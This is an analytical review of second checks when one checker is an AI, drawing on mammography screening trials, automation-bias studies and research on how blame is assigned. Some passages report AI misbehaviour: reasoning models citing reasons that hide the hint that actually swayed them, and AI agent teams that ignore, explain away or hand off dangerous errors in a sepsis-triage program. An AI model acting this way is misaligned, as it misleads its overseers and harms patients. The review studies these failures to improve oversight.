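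However, the stated reason may have had little to do with the diagnosis. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and the questions were not about real patients, so the figures may not hold for a current diagnostic system.

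The result matters most when the model agrees with the physician. If the patient's notes contain the physician's provisional diagnosis, the model might adopt it, as it adopted the hints, and then cite features of the scan as its reasons. It would seem to be an independent second reader, but its agreement would add almost no evidence for the diagnosis. A hospital can reduce this risk by hiding the provisional diagnosis from the model, as it hides one radiologist's verdict from the other.

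People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking, so inaccuracy alone does not distinguish machines from people. A radiologist may cite a shadow in the image after having already decided from a general impression. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a diagnosis was reached. Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations may not improve people's understanding of an AI system and can give them a false sense of justification. They suggest that clinicians also look at indicators of the system's reliability that do not depend on its explanations.

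When a model changes its answer, the change is equally hard to interpret. The model may drop a diagnosis because the physician mentions a drug that explains the test result, as a good colleague would. But if it drops the diagnosis merely because the physician keeps objecting, the physician has learned nothing, just as if they had adjusted an older machine's settings until it agreed. The model's response may read the same in both cases. A hospital could try to tell them apart by giving the model bad objections and seeing whether it still changes its answer.

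These systems therefore weaken Kempt and Nagel's argument only in some conflicts. A physician who can check the reason a model gives, for instance by finding the specks in the image, can accept or reject the diagnosis on that basis and explain the decision to the patient. The machine's inability to answer for the diagnosis then matters less, because the physician can answer for it. But some systems rely on patterns that no human eye can detect. The physician then has nothing to check, and a second physician could not see the pattern either, so a biopsy would probably be more useful than another opinion.

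## What happens to checking when one checker is a machine

Even if a radiologist can resolve a disagreement with a machine, a screening programme still needs to know whether the pair catches as many cancers as two radiologists would, and whether the radiologist keeps looking carefully. Several large studies of breast screening now provide figures, but the machine's role differed between studies, so the results are not all directly comparable.

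### What the machine replaced

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial that added a machine to the usual pair of radiologists for 55,581 women. All three read each image without knowing the others' verdicts. If any of them flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Every woman still had two radiologists, and the researchers worked out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found: 250 cancers for two radiologists, 261 for the first radiologist and the machine, 246 for the machine alone and 269 for all three.

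In another Swedish trial, MASAI, many women did not get a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a programme in which software scored each image for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

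*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women in which AI assisted radiologists but replaced none of them. Two radiologists read every image, and each could choose to use the AI software. The software tagged more than half of the images as normal before anyone read them. If a radiologist then judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

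In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) went back to the images of 45,602 women from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original verdict, replaced the second reader's with a machine's, and had 22 readers settle the resulting cases in pairs, a step known as arbitration.

The table gives each result with the machine first, and the result for two human readers in brackets.

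| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | PRAIM | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The machine's job** | Second reader | Sorting and marking | Tags and alerts | Second reader |
| **Cancers found per 1,000 women** | 4.7 (4.5) | 6.4 (5.0) | 6.7 (5.7) | 7.8 (7.6) |
| **Recalls per 1,000 women** | 28 (29) | 21 (19) | 37 (38) | 39 (42) |
| **Initial readings by people** | Down 50% | Down 44% | No change | Down 46% |
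| **Cancers between screens per 1,000 women** | No comparison | 1.55 (1.76) | Not in the 2025 results | No comparison |

MASAI provides the best evidence because it assigned women at random to screening with or without the machine. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening with the machine and 262 without it, in groups of about 53,000 women. But some tumours grow so slowly that finding them early does no good. Interval cancers, which appear between screens, are a better test of what a programme has missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) found 12 per cent fewer of them with the machine, though the true effect could lie between a 35 per cent reduction and an 18 per cent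 increase. This range met the trial's standard, which allowed the new programme to be at most 20 per cent worse, but did not show that it was better.

Gommers and colleagues also report that the share of all cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with the machine, while the rate of false alarms did not change. These figures imply about 82 interval cancers in the group screened with the machine and 93 in the other. Screening with the machine found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused any trouble.

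PRAIM raises the same doubt more strongly. About six in ten of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, and some such cancers never spread. The radiologists could also see the "normal" tag before they chose which software to use, and some used the new software mainly for images with that tag, so Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and found that the larger and more precise gains came from studies without random assignment, as one would expect if such choices inflated the results.

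The machine saves work, but less than the number of readings suggests. In London, it disagreed with the first reader more often than a second person had. Arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22 per cent at the centre that arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36 and 44 per cent at the two centres. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would add work in a similar way, since it brings in another physician for every conflict.

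### Whether people and machines miss the same cancers

A second reader is most useful if it finds what the first one overlooks, and a machine might do this better than a colleague with the same training. The ScreenTrustCAD trial allows a rough comparison. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later sorted the flagged images by who had flagged them. Of the 235 cancers in their figures, the machine missed 18. Both radiologists found nine of these, and only one radiologist found each of the other nine, so on average a radiologist found 75 per cent of the cancers the machine missed. The average was 65 per cent for cancers that a colleague missed and 77 per cent for all 235. Radiologists therefore did almost as well on the machine's misses as on cancers overall, but worse on each other's misses.

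This comparison makes every overlap look too small, because nobody could count the cancers that all three readers missed. Interval cancers, which come to light after the original readers have passed the mammogram, help to correct this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system flagged 54 per cent of all the cancers that came to light within 39 months, but only 25 per cent of the interval cancers. If the machine's misses were unrelated to the readers', the two percentages should have been about the same. Some of the interval cancers were probably not yet visible to any person or machine. A machine can thus find more additional cancers than a second radiologist would and still leave some that everybody misses.

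### Overruling a machine that is right

A flag doesn't help a woman if reviewers dismiss it. In ScreenTrustCAD, the reviewing radiologists recalled 14.2 per cent of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but 4.6 per cent of those flagged by the machine alone. Yet among the women they recalled, 22 per cent of those flagged by the machine alone had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

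This suggests that the reviewers trusted the machine too little, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Two radiologists had already cleared each image that only the machine flagged, while only one had cleared each image that a single radiologist flagged. The reviewers may also have recalled patients only for the machine's clearest findings. Nobody knows how many cancers were among the 1,800 they dismissed.

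Warren and colleagues could answer that question for London because they knew which women later developed cancer. Before arbitration, the first reader or the machine had flagged 32 per cent of the interval cancers, about twice as many as two human readers. After arbitration, the difference nearly disappeared, with 8.8 per cent flagged when the machine was used and 5.9 per cent with two human readers. The arbitrators overruled the machine in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or later developed it, and correctly overruled it in 2,307 cases in which she did not, so they dismissed about 25 false alarms for every cancer.

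Many of the 93 decisions were also reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. Warren and colleagues knew where the tumour was in 84 of the cases, and the machine had marked the wrong place in 36 of these. An arbitrator who looked there and found nothing had a good reason to reject the flag, even though the woman had cancer. In other cases the machine had marked the tumour but also healthy tissue, which may have made its flag less convincing.

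### Following a machine that is wrong

People can also trust a machine too much and let its output replace their own check, a tendency called *automation bias*. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammography test cases, first on their own and then, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas. The software missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71 per cent of these without help, but only 39 per cent when the software showed nothing suspicious.

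This could undo much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose a machine misses 20 of 100 cancers, and one flag is enough for a recall. A reader who finds 71 per cent of the missed cancers leaves about six undetected, while one who finds 39 per cent leaves about 12. These rates may not hold in a real programme, because Chen's team used a small set of cases in which the machine was wrong far more often than it would be in practice. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because the reader is there to catch the cancers that the machine misses.

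Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when the software had missed the cancer (0.44 instead of 0.47). This change was small compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

Surprisingly, readers correctly passed 39 per cent of the healthy images that the software had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent when they read the same images without the software. The software showed a score of at least 10 out of 100 beside each mark, so a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman.

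It matters when the radiologist sees the machine's result. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists gave their verdicts before they could see it, so it could not sway them. PRAIM's alerts appeared only after the radiologist had judged an image normal, and they led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But its "normal" tags appeared beforehand. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that these tags may make use of automation bias, since a radiologist is less likely to recall a healthy woman whose image is tagged normal.

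### Working less with a machine partner

Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on an image tagged as normal and 67 seconds on other images. This does not show that they were careless, because most of the tagged images were probably easier and the researchers could not measure reading times without the software. The radiologists also had little to find, since the 154,891 tagged images in the AI group yielded only 20 cancers. A programme could openly decide to spend less time on tagged images, and radiologists who followed that policy would deceive nobody, unlike the nurse who signs for a check she has not done.

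An experiment with a robot gives clearer evidence that a machine partner can make people less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable for most of the session but missed five defects near the end. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3.

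Both groups searched almost the whole of each board, took their time and said that they had tried hard. The people with a robot partner apparently searched in the same way but paid less attention, which a supervisor would find hard to notice. Similarly, people who loafed with human partners checked less but did not report less motivation. But the robot experiment cannot separate loafing from automation bias, because an unmarked board both suggested that there was nothing to find and showed that a partner had already checked it.

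*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured effort and trust separately. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true or false, and could see an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers calculated V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an estimate of x. If the AI's estimates are accurate, anyone who simply sided with it would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 95 per cent at an estimate of 0.95.

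When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than if they had always followed it. They also put in less effort in these cases, but this did little harm to their own judgement. The larger problem was that they were too confident in that judgement when they combined it with the AI's estimate, although they gave the estimate itself about the right weight.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases added almost nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026, the researchers estimate that people should still handle some cases, but that this would be only negligibly better than leaving every case to the AI.

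The members of the public who checked facts relied on the AI too little, while Chen's mammogram readers relied on it too much. These findings are compatible because people can examine a flag or a confident estimate, and may reject it because they trust their own impression, whereas an unmarked image gives them no claim to question. The ferry company's captains also had no claim to question when they took silence to mean that the doors were shut. Fact-checking by members of the public is also very different from reading mammograms, so a hospital should test the conclusion about automation before adopting it.

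### Teams made only of AI agents

Software companies now also let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which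 brought the average to at least $1,445.

Teams of agents gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task from how the model behaves alone or how a team behaves on a different task.

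The manager had divided the sepsis program into eight parts, and each agent was responsible for one. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. In the teams running Mythos Preview, agents tested the complete program on real data less often than a single agent did, and so found fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

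The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these lapses could explain. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program scored 24.1 points higher on safety than a team's. Among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the whole program, the difference was 18.4 points. Accounting for whether an agent had noticed harm reduced the difference to 16.8 points, and also accounting for whether one had tried to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. This suggests that failing to act on a problem contributed more to the gap than failing to notice it. However, this is a statistical association, and the same lapses explained much less of the gap for the news recommender.

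Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They use the term for behaviour, so it does not imply that the agents felt anything. An agent that keeps to its assigned part may be following its instructions correctly, because companies generally don't want an agent to rewrite files nobody asked it to touch.

The most obvious remedy was a four-eyes rule, and it did not work reliably. The researchers tried having a separate reviewer approve each part, having the agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. Reviews that specifically asked about safety were no more dependable, and neither was a group chat. Two other changes helped more:

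- **A safety lead.** The manager made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by about 26 points over an ordinary team.
- **A safety document.** The manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This added about 15 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since the agents did not test any more often.

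Together they added about 32 points and were the most reliable remedy in both software tasks. Combining a safety document with an independent ethics lead also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. These results fit the distinction between a second signature and a second check. Eight agents can each properly approve a part without any of them checking whether the whole is safe. It helps to give one of them that job and the power to act on what it finds.

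### Whether different models make the same errors

Studies of language models give limited support to the idea that a company can avoid shared mistakes by having one developer's model check another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

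Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable, and that a model grading other models' answers favours models similar to itself.

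When two models give the same wrong answer, the second falsely confirms the first, just as an AI can confirm a clinician's mistake. These studies cover models available by early 2025, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so the figures may not apply to the models companies use now. The figures are still a reason to measure how often two models fail together before counting the second as an independent check. A person, or a model working from different evidence, may be a more useful check than a second model that is slightly more accurate.

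### What better accuracy settles about a miss

Suppose a woman in the MASAI programme develops cancer between screens and learns that only one radiologist read her image. If she complains that the hospital should have used two, it can reasonably reply that women in the programme had no more interval cancers than women with two readers, and that using one reader freed radiologists for other work. This defends the programme, but it does not show that the radiologist read her image carefully or that anybody was checking whether the software worked properly on the hospital's machines.

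Average accuracy can also improve while some women do worse. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing the second radiologist with the machine would have found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged and missed eight that only the second radiologist had flagged. That is a net gain of 11, but eight women would have received a false all-clear. The hospital would not have wronged them by choosing the arrangement that finds more cancers, since nobody could tell beforehand whom it would help, but it would still owe each of them an explanation of what happened in her case.

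Part of that account concerns how suspicious an image must look before the machine flags it, a threshold that people choose. A lower threshold finds more tumours but raises more false alarms. The team testing Google's system at 12 British sites found that the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. Ciurescu and colleagues found that accuracy varied too widely between studies for a programme to assume that published results will hold locally. A hospital is at fault if it installs a machine because of its average record and never tests it, even if that record is excellent.

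The hospital also chooses when radiologists see the machine's result. Because the risk of automation bias is now well known, a hospital that shows the result first should have a reason. In MASAI, the radiologists could see the machine's marks and the programme still did well, which is a reason to show the result first when using that system.

Dembrower and colleagues calculate that the machine, reading alone, would have cut recalls by 47 per cent and found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists. But no physician would have looked at most of the images, which they say raises important questions about medical responsibility. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that Dembrower advises hospitals to have a legal framework in case the machine makes a mistake.

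## How people assign responsibility within teams

If a radiologist and a machine both miss a patient's cancer, the patient will form an opinion about who is to blame, and the hospital, a jury and the radiologist may too. Psychologists have measured how outsiders distribute blame and credit in teams, how members rate their own part afterwards, and how responsible people feel while they are acting. These measures can give different results. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* describes an experiment in which two people took turns making finger movements that set off tones, with one leading and the other following. The followers reported less responsibility for the tones than the leaders, but both partners perceived the gap between movement and tone as shorter than it was, to a similar extent. Psychologists call this shortening *intentional binding* and treat it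 as an indirect sign that someone feels in control.

### Being pivotal and being critical

In 2012, Robert McDonald tied for a seat on the city council of Walton, Kentucky, with 669 votes for each candidate. His wife Katie had offered to hurry to the polls ten minutes before they closed, but he told her that one vote would not matter, and she did not vote. Lagnado and Gerstenberg use this case in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* to explain why people disagree about responsibility. Katie's missing vote was pivotal, since he would have won with it. But nobody had expected it to matter, so beforehand it was not very *critical*.

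Lagnado and Gerstenberg think that people consider both. They measure how close someone came to being pivotal with Chockler and Halpern's formula. They measure criticality by how much of the team's chance of success would disappear if that member failed:

criticality = 1 − (chance of success if the member fails ÷ chance of success if the member succeeds)

Suppose an image shows a tumour and each of the two radiologists has a 50 per cent chance of seeing it. Under the both-readers rule, the programme cannot find the cancer if either radiologist misses it, so each one's criticality is 1. Under the either-reader rule, one radiologist's flag guarantees success, but if that radiologist misses the tumour, there is still a 50 per cent chance that the other will flag it, so each one's criticality is 1/2. If both miss the tumour, the two measures give opposite rankings of the rules.

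| | Either-reader rule | Both-readers rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Pivotality of each miss** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Criticality of each reader** | 1/2 | 1 |

Lagnado and colleagues tested the combined model on 40 people, who rated contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams won if any member succeeded, some won only if all did, and others had a mixed rule. In one mixed game, players A and B both had to succeed, along with at least one of C and D. When all four failed, participants rated A's responsibility for the loss at 48 out of 100 on average. The average was 58 if B had succeeded, and 82 or 90 if the others had done well enough for A's failure to decide the result. A was equally critical throughout, so this increase reflects pivotality. In two other comparisons, A was equally close to being pivotal but more critical, and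 the average rating rose from 31 to 54 in one and from 25 to 66 in the other.

Across all 36 situations, a weighted combination of pivotality and criticality explained 81 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Pivotality alone explained about 59 per cent and criticality alone about 45 per cent.

The closest comparison to double reading is a team of two in which both players fail. Participants held each player more responsible when the team had needed both to succeed than when one success would have been enough. If people judge radiologists the same way, they will hold each one more responsible for a double miss under the both-readers rule. This ranking agrees with Kaiserman's and is the reverse of Chockler and Halpern's. It agrees with Kaiserman's because if a player's success is necessary for a win, that player's failure is sufficient for a loss.

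With one fixed weight for all 36 situations, the combined model narrowly predicts the opposite of this result. It predicts the observed order only if people weigh criticality more heavily in some comparisons than in others, so it would be a less reliable guide to a new case than the figure of 81 per cent suggests.

Criticality explains why a bystander in a crowd seems less responsible than a lone bystander who fails to help. If one person could have stopped an attack, everyone who stood by was pivotal, however many there were. But each was less critical in a larger crowd, because somebody else might have stepped in. If there had been three attackers and exactly three bystanders, all of them needed to stop the attack, the presence of the others would not have made anyone less critical.

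In an earlier experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, participants joined three imaginary teammates in guessing the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Some teams won if at least one guess was exactly right, some if every guess was within two of the answer, and some if the errors added up to no more than six. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than whether each player had been pivotal. But participants also gave more blame for larger errors when the extra size made no difference to the result. For example, when a team lost if anyone was off by more than two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three. People therefore seem to judge both how badly someone performed and what the performance caused. That would explain why they blame a careless second reader even when a colleague catches the cancer.

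### Whether people divide a fixed amount

If people divided a fixed amount of blame among those who failed, each would get more of it when fewer people failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this in *Finding fault* (2012) with 83 students in Jerusalem, who read about four chefs in a television contest. Two chefs each made a starter, one made the main course and one the dessert. The team would win if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter were good.

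When all four dishes failed, the students rated one starter chef's blame at 5.55 out of 7. When only the main course was good, the rating was almost the same, at 5.43. When only the other starter was good, it fell to 4.46 because the team no longer needed a second good starter, even though there were now three people to blame instead of four.

Two more experiments with a different game produced the same pattern. In one, a player's blame rose from 5.75 to 6.95 out of 10 when the teammates had done well enough that the player's success would have won the game. But blame did not rise reliably when only one necessary teammate succeeded and the team would have lost even if the player had succeeded, although Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts a rise.

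The formula also gives all four chefs the same responsibility when every dish fails, but the students blamed the makers of the main course and dessert more. Zultan and colleagues explain this by counting the ways each person could have become pivotal. In their example, a salsa team needs Alice and any one of three men to turn up. If nobody comes, Alice seems most to blame, because her presence would have mattered if any of the men had come, while each man's would have mattered only if Alice had.

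These participants rated each person on a separate scale, so they could have given everybody full blame. Many other studies require people to divide 100 points, which fixes the total amount of blame whether or not people think it is fixed.

### Group size, roles and order

Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002), in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, asked 122 students to take an intelligence test in groups of two, four, six or eight. The researchers told each group, at random, that it had done very well or badly. Each student then divided 100 points of responsibility among the members and separately rated each member's contribution from 1 to 5.

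| Group size | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility claimed for oneself** | 52% | 28% | 18% | 13% |
| **Rating of own contribution** | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Students claimed slightly more than an equal share of responsibility, with members' claims adding up to between 104 and 111 per cent. Those in groups of eight claimed only a quarter as much responsibility as those in pairs, but they rated their own contribution only about a fifth lower when the ratings did not have to fit into a total. Contribution and responsibility are different, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent dilution of responsibility comes from asking people to divide a fixed number of points.

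People's roles also affected their answers. In groups that had supposedly failed, students who saw themselves as the leader claimed 42 per cent of the responsibility on average, and the others claimed 24 per cent. In successful groups, the difference was small and not statistically significant, so the leaders were not just claiming credit.

The order in which people act can affect how responsible they feel, even when they do the same work. Forsyth and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Alvin Zander, in which boys worked in threes to make designs from dominoes. The boy who placed the first domino felt more responsible for the group's performance than the other two. Similarly, followers in the finger-tapping experiment reported less responsibility than leaders. A manager who approves payments that a clerk has prepared might also feel like a follower, although the manager's approval releases the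 money. Both studies measured people's views of their own part, so they do not show that outsiders would blame the clerk more.

Self-interest affects such ratings inconsistently. In an older experiment that Forsyth and colleagues describe, people divided 100 points among themselves, a partner and the situation. After a success they gave themselves 39 points and the partner 33, and after a failure 33 and 37. But in Forsyth's own groups of four, students claimed more of the responsibility for a failure (32 per cent) than for a success (25 per cent).

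### More responsibility for the human in a mixed pair

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a person more responsible for a mistake when that person worked with an AI system than with another person, although they might be expected to blame the machine. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a pair who processed bank loans, either two people or a person and an AI system. An audit found that the pair had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story did not indicate which partner was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider, where 100 meant that it lay entirely with the person named in the table.

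| Study | Person judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| **2, serious harm** | Another employee | About 65 | 51 |
| **2, minor harm** | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| **3** | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| **4** | Another employee | 64 | 55 |
| **4** | The participant | 56 | 45 |

Self-interest led people to assign themselves less responsibility than they assigned another employee in the same position, but having an AI partner changed both ratings by about the same amount.

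Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI was less free to choose its actions than a human colleague, and in the second study this perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference. They also thought the AI had less of a mind, but that did not predict how they assigned responsibility. The evidence on autonomy is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy just after responsibility, on the same kind of slider between the same two partners. A general tendency to move sliders towards the human would have produced some of the association.

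The slider causes a more serious problem because anyone who thought an AI could bear only a little responsibility had to give the rest to the human, even if they thought the human no more at fault than before. The studies therefore show that people assign a larger share of responsibility to the human, but not that they blame the human more in absolute terms. Lang and colleagues describe a process of elimination in which the radiologist must bear whatever responsibility the machine cannot, but the slider required participants to answer this way whether or not they reasoned so.

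Other evidence suggests that a machine can receive less responsibility without its partner taking on more. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined experiments in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed equally well. In 12 studies, people assigned the machine less responsibility than the human, by about half a standard deviation. In nine studies, they felt equally in control of their own actions with either partner. These studies appeared by early 2024, so most involved less capable machines than those now in use. The difference in responsibility also varied a good deal between studies.

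### Overseers with fewer options

In many workplaces, an AI system limits what its human overseer can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. After each warning, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one.

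Participants with one option felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one option also felt that they had caused the crash less and had known less about the situation. They held the AI's developer about as responsible as the other groups did, so they did not offset their lower ratings of themselves by assigning the developer more responsibility. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly only between participants with one option and those with six.

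People also acted faster and more often correctly when they had just one option. Cutting the options from six to two brought no significant improvement, presumably because people could still choose the wrong one. An employer who wants fewer crashes therefore has a reason to leave overseers with one option, but overseers who can only agree will not feel that the decision is theirs. They could in theory reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues do not regard rejecting them all as a meaningful choice because it could not save the drone.

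The last emergency shows that these feelings can be a poor guide to how much control people have. Participants could not prevent that crash whether they had one option or six, but they did not know this. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit such feelings by offering choices that make no difference. A hospital could do the same by giving radiologists a button to overrule the software but no time to form their own opinion. The radiologists might then feel responsible for results they had no real chance to change.

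### More blame for the machine

In other studies, people readily blame machines. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 young adults to judge a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In one version of the story, the AI only found and organised documents. In another, it recommended a decision that a human reviewer could examine and reject. In a third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. Participants rated the reviewer's and the AI's responsibility separately, from 1 to 7.

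| The AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Organised documents** | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| **Made a recommendation** | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| **Did most of the analysis** | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The reviewer's responsibility rating fell as the AI's rose, but the AI's rose by more, so participants were not just dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two. The versions with a more capable AI also gave the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to intervene, so the study cannot show which change mattered most. Participants may therefore have had good reason to give the reviewer a lower rating in the third version.

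Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied what happens to a machine's share of the fault when the law does not recognise it (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). They taught 199 American mock jurors the main tests of legal fault, such as whether the harm was foreseeable. The jurors read about accidents involving generative AI and divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that ran the system, the person who used it and the AI itself. In one story, criminals cloned a voice from a woman's online videos and faked a kidnapping, and her husband paid without checking.

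About 36 per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the percentages again. Jurors who had blamed the AI often moved some of its share to the user or the victim rather than to the company that ran it. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. Nguyen and colleagues compare this "blame leakage" with Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a machine's failure. Leakage to the victim can cost the victim money, because some American rules reduce or even cancel compensation for people who were partly at fault.

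### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the loan studies compared a machine with a person, while the legal study compared machines with larger and smaller roles. People can hold a machine less responsible than a person in the same job and still hold it more responsible as it takes over more of the work. In the second loan study, the AI still received about a third of the responsibility, although less than a human colleague would have.

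Who carries out the harmful act also matters. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* describes an experiment in which one party asked the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack into bank accounts. Participants mainly blamed whichever one did the hacking, human or AI. The results differed when the first party had specifically ordered the hacking, so participants did not simply blame whoever acted.

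Advisers have less control over a decision than partners do. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed advice to behave selfishly or generously. They assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser, by 2 to 3 points. In the loan studies, the difference was in the same direction but larger, at 7 to 14 points. The gap may be smaller for advisers partly because the person who took the advice had clearly made the decision, whereas nobody could tell which partner had mishandled the loans.

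Nguyen and colleagues mention a similar conflict in research on cars. When a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In another experiment, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. To predict whom patients will blame, a hospital that uses AI would therefore have to consider whether the software had advised the radiologist, replaced a colleague or made the decision alone.

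### What these judgements can show

Lagnado and Gerstenberg connect their two measures with two senses of responsibility. Pivotality concerns what someone's action caused, and criticality concerns the role that others expected the person to play. This distinction makes ordinary judgements look less confused, because people who disagree about whether Katie McDonald was responsible for the tie may be thinking of different senses. But criticality is only part of role responsibility, because it depends on what the team needs from someone rather than on the person's duties. A parent has a duty to feed a child even if a reliable neighbour would otherwise do it.

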